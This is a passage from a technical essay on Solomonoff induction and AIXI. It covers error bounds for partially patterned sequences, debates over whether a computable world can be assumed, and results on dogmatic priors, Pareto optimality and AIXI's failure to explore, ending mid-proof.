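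Suppose a k-bit program decides which strings obey the pattern. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the squares of M's errors, on the bits that the pattern fixes, add up to at most a constant times k⁴ × 4^k. The errors therefore tend to zero, and this proof does not need the unpublished theorem. If the errors are raised to any power γ above one instead of squared, their sum is at most a constant times k^(2γ) × 2^(γk). These bounds are very weak. For k = 20, the bound on the squared errors is 1.8 × 10^17 times the constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a bound polynomial in k is possible.

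If a k-bit program generates the whole sequence, M's plain errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. No such bound exists when only some of the bits follow a pattern, even if the pattern is just that each bit is repeated. Let y be the odd-numbered bits so far. Any program that prints y and stops can be changed to print each bit twice but get the last copy wrong, so M's error on that copy is also at least a constant times 2^(−K(y))/M(y). Andreev and Kumok construct an infinite sequence along which these ratios add up to infinity. If we write each of its bits twice, M's errors on the copies therefore add up to infinity.

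They do so extremely slowly. For infinitely many N, Bauwens and Kuznetsov find strings of N bits on which the sum is at least a constant times log N/(log log N)². With base-2 logarithms, this expression is only about 10 when N = 2^1000. They also show that, for any fixed pattern, the sum over the first N bits is at most a constant times (log N)² (log log N)².

Andreev and Kumok's sequence can be a list of yes-or-no answers in which a program eventually confirms every yes, so it is as compressible as the list of halting programs. M's total error on the copied bits is therefore finite on average when the odd bits are coin tosses, but it can be infinite when the odd bits are highly compressible and uncomputable.

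### The game behind the bounds

Bauwens and Kuznetsov derive both kinds of result from a game that Andreev and Kumok introduced. Alice and Bob play on the tree of all finite strings. Alice places weights on strings, with a total of at most one. Bob sends at most one unit of flow down the tree from the empty string, and the flow out of a string cannot exceed the flow into it. Both players can increase these amounts later but cannot reduce them. Alice wins if the sum of (weight/flow)^γ over the strings along some branch exceeds a target s.

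Alice's weight on a string represents the probability of breaking the pattern there, and Bob's flow represents a predictor that follows the pattern. A program can approximate M from below, so it can play as Alice, using the values M assigns to violations as her weights. If Bob has a computable winning strategy against her, his flow defines a semimeasure in M's mixture, and the ratios stay small. By dominance, M's errors are at most about 2^k times those ratios. In Solomonoff's proof, a logarithm turns this factor into k bits, but here it multiplies every error, so the bound is exponential in k.

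Take γ = 1 and a target of 1. If Alice had to place all her weights at once, Bob could win by dividing his flow at each string in proportion to the weights below. But she can wait, as in this small game, which begins with a move from Andreev and Kumok:

1. Alice puts 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on 00. Bob must send exactly 1/2 to 0 and pass all of it on to 00. If he sends less to either string, the ratios on this branch add up to more than 1. If he sends more than 1/2 to 0, less than 1/2 remains for the string 1, and Alice wins by putting her remaining 1/2 there.
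2. Alice puts 1/4 on 01. To keep the sum on that branch at 1 or below, Bob must send at least another 0.354 through 0 to 01.
3. At most 0.146 is left for the string 1. Alice puts her last 1/4 there, and the ratio is at least 1.7.

On larger trees she can repeat such tricks to reach any target, which is why the plain errors have no fixed bound.

For γ above one, Bob can win if the target is high enough. Suppose he wants no branch to have C strings with ratios above 1/C. Whenever a branch does, he sends just enough flow down it to bring one of those ratios down to 1/C. An amount δ of flow covers a further δ/C of Alice's weight at each of the C strings, or δ in total. She has only one unit of weight, so he never needs more than one unit of flow.

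By dividing his flow among many such strategies, Bob can ensure that, for every i, fewer than i(i+1) × 2^i of the ratios on a branch lie between 2^(−i) and 2^(1−i). The plain ratios in that range could add up to nearly 2i(i+1), which gives no finite total over all i. Their squares add up to at most 4i(i+1)/2^i, and the total over all i is at most 32. (A small change to the strategy takes care of ratios above one.)

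### Learning labels without learning the inputs

Predicting selected bits includes online classification, in which a learner repeatedly receives an input, predicts its label and then sees the correct label. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white from colour films in mp4 files. A short program might do this well, but a realistic law for the films themselves would have to describe what people film and how, and it is unclear what "realistic" would mean.

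Solomonoff's theorem bounds M's errors in terms of the description length of both the classifier and the law that generates the films. If the classifier takes 10,000 bits to describe and the law takes a billion, the bound depends on about a billion bits. The law's description length should not count in this task, because the learner only has to predict the labels. An opponent could even choose the films, as long as the labels follow the rule.

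Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a bound that depends only on the classifier. If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed computable time limit, then for any inputs, the squares of M's errors on the labels add up to at most a constant times k³ (log k)⁴. The constant depends on the time limit.

The proof adapts the halving algorithm, which predicts by majority vote among the classifiers that have made no mistakes. Each wrong vote eliminates at least half of them, so with 2^k classifiers there are at most k wrong votes. The time limit lets a program list all the classifiers of up to k bits, replacing the output of any that run too long, so Bob can play against all of them at once. His strategy depends on k but not on which classifier is correct, which avoids the factor of 2^k.

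The plain errors can still add up without limit, even if every label is 0. A variant called online algorithmic probability does better. It takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels, so each hypothesis has to describe only the classifier. Its plain errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, with no time limit on the classifier. For the 10,000-bit film classifier that is about 6,900 plus the constant. (AIXI uses a mixture of this kind, with the agent's actions as inputs.)

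The table compares the bounds for k = 20, leaving out the unknown constants.

| What the predictor has to learn | Errors added up | Bound | Value for k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole computable sequence | plain | k ln 2 | 14 |
| Bits fixed by a pattern, the rest arbitrary | squared | k⁴ × 4^k | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| Labels from a classifier with a time limit | squared | k³ (log₂ k)⁴ | 2.8 million |
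| Labels, with online algorithmic probability | plain | k ln 2 | 14 |

### Coin tosses between an adversary's bits

Garrabrant's second question in *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* concerns a pattern that fixes only probabilities. The odd-numbered bits are fair coin tosses, and an adversary who sees all the earlier bits chooses each even-numbered bit in an uncomputable way. Garrabrant asks whether M's probability for a 1 on the odd-numbered bits converges to one half.

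M's forecasts for the coin tosses converge to one half with probability one if the adversary always chooses the bit to which M assigns the lower probability. M then loses at least one bit on each of the adversary's choices. A predictor that assigns probability one half to every bit loses exactly one bit each time, and M's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 20 bits if the law of the fair coin takes 20 bits to describe. M's expected extra loss on the coin tosses is therefore at most 20 bits in total. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared errors on those tosses have a finite expected sum, which implies the convergence.

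M also does well if the adversary reads from a list fixed in advance whose description grows more slowly than its length, such as the list of halting programs. Large errors on the tosses are then rare on average, but this does not prove that they ever stop.

An adversary could also mix predictable and unpredictable bits and react to the coin. M's gains on the predictable bits could then offset repeated errors on the tosses, so the errors would not show up in the regret bound. Lattimore and colleagues list probabilistic patterns as an open problem, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov's theorems cover only bits that a pattern fully determines. Garrabrant's question appears to remain open for M itself.

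Other predictors do have this guarantee. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a version of M whose hypotheses can query an oracle about the output probabilities of machines that use the same oracle. The oracle's answers may be random in borderline cases, which avoids the contradiction in Putnam's argument. This predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class, so the class also contains the hybrid that uses the predictor's forecasts wherever a rule makes no prediction. Dominance then bounds the predictor's extra loss on the selected bits, and its forecasts for the coin tosses converge to one half with probability one, whatever the adversary does.

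Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, describes a forecaster that works like a prediction market. Gamblers bet on partial descriptions of the world, and the forecaster sets prices at which they cannot jointly make a profit. A description can cover more than selected positions in the data. For example, it might state that each of a sensor's three possible readings always has a probability of at least 0.1, because the sensor gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time. Kosoy proves that the forecasts converge to every true description on a countable list, even if the rest of the environment reacts to the forecasts, but gives no rate of convergence.

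For next-bit forecasts, Kosoy points to a simpler setting in online learning called sleeping experts, in which rules may abstain. We can give each computable rule of this kind a positive weight and take the weighted average of the forecasts made at each step. A rule's weight stays the same when it abstains. When it makes a forecast, we multiply its weight by the probability it gave to the actual bit and divide by the probability that the average gave. The total weight never changes, so a rule that starts with weight 2^(−50) can beat the average by at most 50 bits over all the steps on which it makes a forecast. This covers both the copies and the coin tosses, whatever the other bits are.

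This predictor is no more computable than M. M's guarantee is weaker because every hypothesis in its class must assign probabilities to the whole sequence. M still learns any computable rule that fully determines the selected bits, but the proven rate can be extremely slow.

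## Whether the assumption of a computable world can be justified

The convergence theorem assumes that a computable law generates the data. Before asking whether we have any reason to believe this, we consider what happens to a learner who tries to assume nothing.

### The uniform prior and Hume's problem

Suppose a learner refuses to favour any sequence and gives every string of n bits the same probability, 2^(−n). After any n bits, the probability of a 1 is then

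2^(−(n+1)) / 2^(−n) = 1/2.

Even a million zeros in a row make no difference, so the learner never learns anything.

Under this uniform prior, every rule for guessing the next bit makes the same number of errors on average. For example, across the eight strings of three bits, any rule makes no errors on one string, one error on three strings, two errors on another three, and three errors on the last. That is 12 errors over eight strings, or 1.5 per string. On strings of n bits, the average is n/2. The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning extend this result to other tasks. As Rathmanner and Hutter describe them, all learning algorithms do equally well, or badly, on average over all possible data sets.

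Predictors do differ in log loss here, since any predictor that departs from one half loses more on average than one that never does. But M's average excess loss is at most the few bits needed to describe the fair coin, so a learner who allows for patterns loses only slightly more if there are none.

The uniform prior is itself a strong assumption. It is the distribution of fair coin tosses, so anyone who adopts it is certain that the past has no bearing on the future. Rathmanner and Hutter show that indifference can also lead to quite different priors. Suppose we draw 1,000 balls with replacement from an urn of black and white balls. If we treat all 2^1000 colour sequences as equally likely, the probability that between 450 and 550 balls are black is above 99.8%. If we instead treat all 1,001 possible numbers of black balls as equally likely, that probability is only about 10%. After 900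 black balls in a row, the probability that the next ball is black is still one half under the first prior. Under the second it is 99.9%, provided all orders with the same number of black balls are equally likely.

David Hume argued that every inference from past to future presupposes that nature is uniform. Our only evidence for this uniformity is that it has held so far, and relying on that evidence presupposes uniformity again. Rathmanner and Hutter call the no-free-lunch assumption absurd for the real world, because the world is full of structure. They mention that compression programs based on fractals work well on pictures of natural scenery, and that numbers with short descriptions are especially common on the internet. But a person with a uniform prior could accept all of this and still expect future observations to be as random as coin tosses, because the evidence can only persuade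 someone whose prior allows learning from it.

Their partial answer to Hume is a bound on M's future errors. After the data x, which consist of n observations, M's expected total error from then on is at most

(K(μ | x) + K(n)) × ln 2 + constant,

where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program for the law μ that may use x as input. (The error here is a distance between M's probabilities and the true ones.) Suppose the data consist of one picture repeated forever, and the picture takes a million bits to describe. The bound is about 690,000 at the start, but after one complete copy it is small, because a short program can repeat what it has already seen. If the future will be very different from the past, K(μ | x) stays large. The bound therefore does not assume that nature is uniform, though it is useful only to the extent that it is. It still assumes that μ is computable.

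### How weak the assumption is

Rathmanner and Hutter call computability a very weak assumption. Unlike the assumptions of many statistical theorems, it does not require successive observations to be independent or the law generating them to stay the same over time. They argue that a system with precise rules is usually computable, and that every physical system we know of is computable.

The philosopher Colin Howson held that any prior must suit some circumstances and not others, so we can justify an inductive inference only relative to assumptions. Sterkenburg applies this to Solomonoff's theory. Like Howson and Schervish, he regards computability as a restriction on nature, though a very general one. To call the theory universal, we would have to believe that we can only encounter sequences generated by a computable process. This belief could rest on the physical Church–Turing thesis,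 the claim that a computer can in principle calculate the behaviour of any physical system, or at least its probabilities. Sterkenburg finds this position hard to evaluate.

Observation alone cannot settle whether the world is computable. Any finite record is the beginning of a computable sequence, because a program can print the record and then zeros forever. It is also the beginning of uncountably many uncomputable sequences.

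For the same reason, computability alone guarantees nothing about a finite stretch of data. Solomonoff's bound is useful for such data only if the law has a description that is short compared with the data, which is a much stronger assumption than computability.

In another respect, the assumption of a computable world is stronger than necessary for M to predict well. M can predict well whenever some short computable predictor does, even if the true law is uncomputable, as the coin with an uncomputable bias shows. The assumption that matters for M's success is therefore that a short program can predict the data well.

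### Does Occam's razor do any work?

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. M seems to follow it, because it gives a law ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)). Sterkenburg argues that the theorems depend on dominance instead. If a mixture gives the true law μ any positive weight w, the same proof limits the expected sum of squared errors to

(ln 2)/2 × log₂(1/w).

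Suppose we swap the weights of the fair coin, which takes 20 bits to describe, and a law that takes 1,000 bits. The bound for the coin rises from about 7 to about 350, and the bound for the other law falls from about 350 to about 7. The predictor still converges under both laws, so the preference for simplicity affects only how many errors the theorem allows before convergence.

A defender of the razor can reply that these numbers matter to anyone with a finite amount of data. The weights cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would have an infinite sum. Nearly all laws must therefore have tiny weights, and 2^(−K(ν)) is close to the best choice for all of them at once. Suppose a 200-bit program assigns weights to a list of laws and gives one of them the weight 2^(−50). Shannon's method gives that law a code word of about 50 bits, so the program and the code word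 together describe it in about 250 bits. M's guarantee is therefore at most about 200 bits worse than that of the rival weighting, both for this law and for every other law on the list. Rathmanner and Hutter claim more generally that any other reasonable prior gives bounds that are about the same or weaker.

They also derive the razor from indifference. If all programs of a given length are equally likely, a program that needs 10 bits fewer than another leaves 10 more bits free. Those bits can take 1,024 values without changing the output, so the shorter program counts 1,024 times as much. Indifference about programs therefore favours data with short descriptions, whereas indifference about sequences makes learning impossible. Choosing between the two is also an assumption. Sterkenburg showed earlier that feeding the machine flips of a biased coin yields the same class of predictors, so programs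 need not be equally likely.

Sterkenburg also objects that every computable predictor corresponds to a code in which the data it assigns high probability have short descriptions, so every such predictor is biased toward simplicity in some sense. The advice to prefer simple theories is then empty until someone specifies the code. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest using a natural machine, for instance one with a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, but they admit that nobody has agreed on one.

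The defender is right that the weights affect how quickly M learns. But for M to quickly learn the laws we actually encounter, those laws must have short descriptions on the machines we find natural. This is an additional assumption about the world, and it does not follow from the mathematics.

### Quantum outcomes and chaos

A photon that meets a half-silvered mirror either passes through or bounces off. According to quantum mechanics, each outcome can have a probability of one half, independently of the outcomes for earlier photons. A long record of outcomes is then almost certainly incompressible, even though it follows the same law as tosses of a fair coin. If quantum mechanics is right, the world's history is probably incompressible too, though a computable probabilistic law may generate it.

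Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, argues that physics supports the assumption of a computable law. The state of a finite quantum system has finitely many parameters and determines the probabilities of all measurements. David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. The Bekenstein bound limits the entropy of any region of finite size and energy. Özkural concludes that Solomonoff's theorem applies to every physical source of data, and calls this "physically proven".

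Deutsch's principle and the Bekenstein bound do not establish that the world is computable. Deutsch's principle is a form of the physical Church–Turing thesis, so it cannot be independent evidence for that thesis. A single parameter can make a law uncomputable. If we prepare an electron's spin in one direction and measure it along an axis at an angle θ, the probability that the two agree is cos²(θ/2), which is uncomputable for most angles. The Bekenstein bound limits a system's entropy, but finite entropy does not make a law computable, since a coin with an uncomputable bias has an entropy of at most one bit per toss. The bound also permits extremely complex systems. For a sphere with a radius of one metre that contains one kilogram of matter, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits.

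Özkural denies that uncomputable real numbers can exist in nature, because a random real number would contain infinite information, contrary to the Bekenstein bound, and because the uncertainty principle limits the precision of physical quantities. Whether a single angle is computable hardly matters for prediction, since M's excess loss on a coin with a fixed, uncomputable bias grows very slowly.

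Classical chaos raises a similar question, because the future of a chaotic system depends on the exact values of its initial conditions. One chaotic system starts with a number between 0 and 1, and at each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part. If we record a 0 when the current number is below one half and a 1 otherwise, we get the binary digits of the starting number. Starting from 0.3, for example, the numbers are 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, so the record begins 010011.

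If the starting point is random and uniformly distributed, the record has the same distribution as a sequence of fair coin flips. The rule is deterministic and simple, but almost every starting point is uncomputable, so almost every record is incompressible. Someone who knows the starting point to 50 binary places can predict 50 steps and must then guess. M's predictions converge to one half, which is also the best forecast for anyone who has only the record. The theorem therefore still holds for chaotic systems as long as some computable law describes how the initial conditions are distributed.

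This evidence is indirect, because it shows only that our best theories have computable laws when their parameters are computable, and Hume's problem applies to those theories too. Sienicki (2024), in *Algorithmic Idealism I*, emphasises that the convergence theorem does not itself prove that a computable law generates the physical world. He discusses work by the physicist Markus Müller, who instead takes universal induction as the basic law for what an observer will experience next. In a simple model in which observers never forget, Müller proves that their data come to look as if a computable external world produced them. This replaces the assumption that the external world is computable with the assumption that universal induction governs experience.

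### Are empirical data compressible?

The philosopher of science James McAllister argued in 2003 that empirical data sets are incompressible because every measurement depends partly on disturbances that follow no pattern. He concluded that a scientific theory picks out a pattern that the data exhibit with a certain amount of noise, rather than compressing the data. Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied in 2005 that empirical data sets can be compressed, giving theoretical arguments and examples.

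Data can be compressible even if it contains incompressible noise. Suppose an instrument gives readings from 000 to 999, and a theory predicts each reading to within a range of ten values. Writing out a reading in full takes about 10 bits. With the theory, we need to record only which of the ten values occurred, which takes about 3.3 bits. For 1,000 readings, the total falls from about 10,000 bits to about 3,300 plus the length of the theory, even if those 3,300 bits are random.

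The proportion saved depends on the instrument's precision. If it recorded ten digits instead of three and the theory were no more accurate, the theory would still save two digits per reading, but this would be 20% of the record instead of 67%. McAllister is therefore right that most of a very detailed record can be noise, but this does not prevent compression, as Twardy, Gardner and Dowe argue. Solomonoff's theorem applies at either level of precision if the theory and the distribution of the noise together form a computable law.

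Goldblum and colleagues (2024) provided further evidence of structure by showing that neural networks designed for images can also compress data sets from seemingly unrelated fields. They argue that real problems tend to produce data of low complexity, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems average uniformly over all possible problems. But people usually collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so these data sets are not a fair sample of everything that happens.

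Sterkenburg discusses a related result by Mingard and colleagues, who found that a neural network with randomly chosen parameters tends to compute functions that a common compression algorithm can describe briefly, and that this tendency suits real data. He finds this interesting, but thinks it identifies one particular bias that works for certain kinds of data. He thinks linking that bias to a universal preference for simplicity explains nothing more.

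### Larger hypothesis classes

If computability is too restrictive, we could add more laws to the mixture. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, points out that the larger the class, the weaker the assumption that it contains the true law. Any countable class has a mixture that dominates all its members, even if they are uncomputable. But such a mixture may be even further from computable than M.

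Hutter considers limit-computable laws. For each probability, a program can produce estimates that converge to it, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. These are exactly the laws whose probabilities a program with a halting oracle can calculate to any accuracy. Putnam's argument therefore also applies to programs that use the oracle, so no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures.

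Jürgen Schmidhuber found a class that lies between M's class and the limit-computable semimeasures. For each member of this class, a program can approximate from below the total probability of any string and all strings of the same length that come after it alphabetically, but possibly not the probability of the string alone. Hutter notes that this class, like M's, contains a mixture that dominates all its members.

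The class includes the law that gives probability one to the digits of Chaitin's constant, because the running total for that constant never falls. On the orb that emits those digits, Schmidhuber's mixture would lose only a fixed number of bits in total, whereas M loses about one bit per digit. But a halting oracle can still compute a sequence that defeats this mixture, and mixtures that use stronger oracles can be defeated in the same way by sequences computed with still stronger ones.

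Rathmanner and Hutter remark that we could add all uncomputable laws to M without changing its predictions. No program describes such a law, so its weight would be zero. Adding these laws does not weaken the assumption, since a weight of zero stays at zero however well the law predicts.

Dai objects to this kind of certainty in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose we base a wider form of induction on a formal language that can describe many uncomputable objects. Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define which of its own sentences are true. So if aliens claimed to have a device that recognises all the true sentences of the language, this form of induction would give their claim probability zero. Dai thinks we would give it a small positive probability.

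His other argument applies to any probability distribution P over the whole numbers. Let x be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below some extremely small positive threshold. This description of x is short, so Dai thinks a universal distribution should give x a higher probability than P does. One commenter replied that this is not a description in the sense M uses, because nobody can use it to compute x. Someone asked in another comment how we can be sure that no uncomputable physics would let us build a device that finds x.

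A third commenter suggested that, if such a device existed, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever it can output. We could then build a new mixture, but Dai's argument would apply to that mixture too. His argument is a reason not to assume that any formal class contains every possibility. It does not show that M would predict worse than a computable person, and the regret bound limits any such shortfall to a fixed number of bits.

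### A computable world larger than the agent

Even if the world were proved to be computable, a real agent might still be unable to learn its law. According to the big world hypothesis, the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent lacks the capacity to learn a final, optimal solution. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive this limit from the agent being part of its environment, whereas earlier work had usually imposed a limit on the agent's memory or computing power from outside.

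One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The rule takes a few lines to write down, yet the grid can carry out any computation, so it can contain an agent of any finite size. Such an agent is always smaller than the grid, however much its capacity grows.

Predictions in this world can require a lot of information. The colour of a cell two steps from now depends on a block of 25 cells, and its colour 1,000 steps from now can depend on about four million. The agent may not have observed these cells or have enough memory to store them. M and AIXI avoid the memory limit because they are outside the environment and have unlimited computing power, but any program that approximates them must run inside the world and is subject to that limit.

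Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that an agent in such a world must never stop learning. That conclusion depends on the goal they set, which rewards an agent for behaviour that becomes more complex while remaining predictable from its past experience. An agent with a simpler goal, such as staying in one place, might do well with a fixed policy. The limit on prediction, however, holds for any goal. A world can have a short, computable law and still contain no agent with enough information and memory to use that law to predict what it will observe.

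## What AIXI is guaranteed when its environment is computable

AIXI extends Solomonoff's method from prediction, where forecasts don't affect the data, to agents whose actions partly determine what they observe. M predicts well if a computable law generates the data, which raises the question of whether AIXI acts well in a computable environment.

### Values and AIXI's decision rule

At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ from a finite set. The environment responds with a percept eₜ, consisting of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history h is the record of all earlier actions and percepts. A policy π is a rule that chooses the next action based on the history, possibly at random. An environment ν assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action.

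The agent also has a discount function, which gives the reward at step t a weight γₜ. The weights have a finite sum. The value of a policy is the expected weighted average of its future rewards:

V(π, ν, h) = E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …] / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …),

where the expectation is for policy π in environment ν after history h. Values therefore lie between 0 and 1. Under geometric discounting with a factor of 0.9, each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A reward of 1 at every step then has a value of 1, and losing only the first of these rewards lowers it to 0.9. The next 44 steps always carry about 99% of the weight.

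Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives AIXI's rule for an agent that lives for m steps and does not discount. At step t, AIXI takes the action aₜ that achieves the first maximum in

max_aₜ Σ_eₜ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

This formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor, which plays the role of M, is the sum of 2^(−|q|) over all programs q that print the percepts e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ as input. The bracket is the total reward from now on. Each sum averages over the possible next percepts, and each maximum picks the best action given the percepts up to that point. To include discounting, we multiply each reward by its weight and let m grow without limit.

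Because the maxima and sums alternate, the rule takes into account what the agent might learn. Suppose a machine has two levers, and the left one always pays 0.5. The right one pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent gives the first possibility probability p. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the right lever once and then keeping the better lever has the value

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.9 × 0.5.

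This exceeds 0.5 if p is above 1/11. An agent that cared only about the next reward would need p to be above 1/2. AIXI therefore explores, but only when it estimates that exploring will yield more reward.

### AIXI's hypothesis class

AIXI's hypothesis class consists of all lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures. "Conditional" means that each hypothesis assigns probabilities to percepts given the actions, but not to the actions. "Chronological" means that percepts cannot depend on later actions. The other conditions are the same as for M, so the probabilities of the next percept may sum to less than one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, suggest interpreting the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, though their results do not depend on this. Their definition of value counts the missing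 probability as zero reward from then on.

The universal mixture ξ is the weighted sum

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

ξ agrees with the sum over programs in the decision rule in the same sense that the two definitions of M agree. It is also a member of the class.

The class includes noisy environments because its members are probability laws. One example is a lever that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. More generally, the class contains every environment with finitely many hidden states and computable probabilities for moving between them. The data may therefore be incompressible, as in prediction.

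### What AIXI learns about its own policy

If the true environment μ is computable, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy becomes accurate. With probability one, the difference between V(π, ξ, h) and V(π, μ, h) tends to zero along the history that AIXI experiences. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves this for any policy π and any mixture that gives μ positive weight.

The proof starts from dominance, as in the convergence theorem for M. Once we fix a policy, the agent and the environment together generate a sequence, and the mixture dominates the true law of that sequence. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem then implies that the mixture's probabilities for all future events converge to the true ones. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so its error cannot exceed the largest error in these probabilities.

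*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that such convergence does not require the environment to be stationary or to return to earlier states. It also notes that AIXI treats its policy as separate from the world, so its hypotheses describe the environment but not the agent.

This guarantee does not cover actions that AIXI never takes. In the example with two levers, suppose p is 0.05. AIXI then pulls the left lever forever, and its estimate that this policy is worth 0.5 is exactly right from the start. If the right lever in fact pays 1 every time, AIXI earns half of what it could. The two versions of the machine give the same probability to every history in which nobody pulls the right lever, so no amount of data from the left lever changes their relative weights.

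### When the first action decides everything

Hutter uses a pair of environments to show that no policy is optimal in every computable environment. In the first, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step if its first action is 0, and a reward of 0 at every step if its first action is 1. The second is the same with the two actions swapped. Later actions do not affect the rewards in either environment.

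An agent that starts with action 0 gets every reward in the first environment and none in the second, and starting with action 1 reverses this. Over m steps, either agent has a regret of m in one of the environments, compared with an agent that knows which environment it is in. Tossing a fair coin for the first action gives an expected regret of m/2 in each.

Both environments have very short programs, and all the rewards after the first are the same, so they are easy to predict. But the agent learns which environment it is in only from the first reward, when it is too late to act on this. By contrast, a predictor that guesses the first bit wrong loses one point and can predict every later bit correctly.

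Learning can be slow even when mistakes have no lasting effect. In another of Hutter's examples, one of many possible actions always earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. Suppose the actions are the 2^20 possible 20-bit codes. Whatever order a policy tries them in, it fails 1,048,575 times before it succeeds in one of these environments, because each failure rules out only one code. By contrast, when M predicts a computable sequence, a wrong guess about a bit reveals the right answer, and M makes at most about as many wrong guesses as the sequence's program has bits. Hutter concludes that no useful bound for AIXI can depend on the complexity of the environment alone.

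### The dogmatic prior

The choice of universal machine also matters much more for AIXI than for M. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy π, some universal mixture makes AIXI follow π unless the future reward it expects from π becomes very low. They call such a mixture a dogmatic prior.

They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and construct an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. After the first action that differs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. Since π is computable, ν belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. They then choose a small number ε and form the new mixture

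ξ′ = (1/2) ν + (ε/2) ξ.

This mixture is also universal, because it gives positive weight to every environment to which ξ gives positive weight.

As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything that happens, so their posterior weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, ν keeps 99% of the weight.

At each step, AIXI compares following π with deviating from it. Following π has the same value under ξ′ as under ξ. Deviating has a value of zero under ν and at most one under ξ, so its value under ξ′ is at most ε/(1 + ε), or 0.0099. Suppose that under ξ, π has a value of 0.02 and some other policy has a value of nearly 1. AIXI with the dogmatic prior still follows π, because 0.02 is more than 0.0099. It never deviates, even though a single deviation would show that the punishment does not exist.

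The dogmatic mixture predicts almost as well as ξ. Their forecasts are the same on any history that follows π, and on any other history the mixture's total log loss is at most 7.6 bits higher when ε is 0.01. Changing the machine therefore hardly affects a predictor, but it can deprive an agent of almost all its reward at every step, so AIXI has no equivalent of the invariance theorem.

In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π is right on only every third bit, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to an average reward of 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random. AIXI succeeds at this task if it maximizes only the next reward. On a predictable sequence, ξ soon predicts when π's next guess will be wrong. The expected reward for making that guess then falls below ε, so AIXI risks almost nothing by trying the other bit.

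They also construct an indifference prior for an agent with two actions and a lifetime of m steps. The universal machine uses the first m bits of its program to flip or keep each of the agent's actions before passing it to the environment. Since all values of these bits are equally likely, AIXI's forecasts do not depend on its actions, and every policy looks equally good. Every program for this machine is longer than m bits, so we might well dismiss the machine as unnatural.

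Rathmanner and Hutter suggest requiring a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, but dogmatic priors are harder to exclude this way. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine's interpreter needs little more than a description of the policy π and ε, and this description is short for a policy such as "do nothing".

The same construction affects Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages a policy's value over all computable environments with universal weights. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure uses AIXI's own mixture, but an AIXI with a different mixture can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal mixture. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

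### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal for every choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

Suppose some policy σ did at least as well as π everywhere and better somewhere. Then both policies can reach some history after which they choose different actions. We can construct an environment that produces the percepts in that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one π chooses and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π does better than σ, which contradicts the assumption.

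The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. The argument therefore depends only on the hypothesis class being rich enough to contain, for every choice, one environment that rewards it and another that penalises it.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard. It requires that, in every environment in the class, the policy's value approach the highest value still achievable from the history the agent has reached. In Hutter's pair of environments, an agent that makes the wrong first choice therefore counts as optimal from then on, because every policy then earns nothing.

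Laurent Orseau proved that for every universal mixture, AIXI fails to meet even this standard in some computable environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a proof that uses the guarantee about AIXI's own policy.

Suppose an environment has two actions. The first gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The second, if taken at step t, starts a detour with no reward, which is so long that the rewards after it carry at most 1/t of the remaining weight. An agent that starts a detour at step t therefore has a value of at most 1/t.

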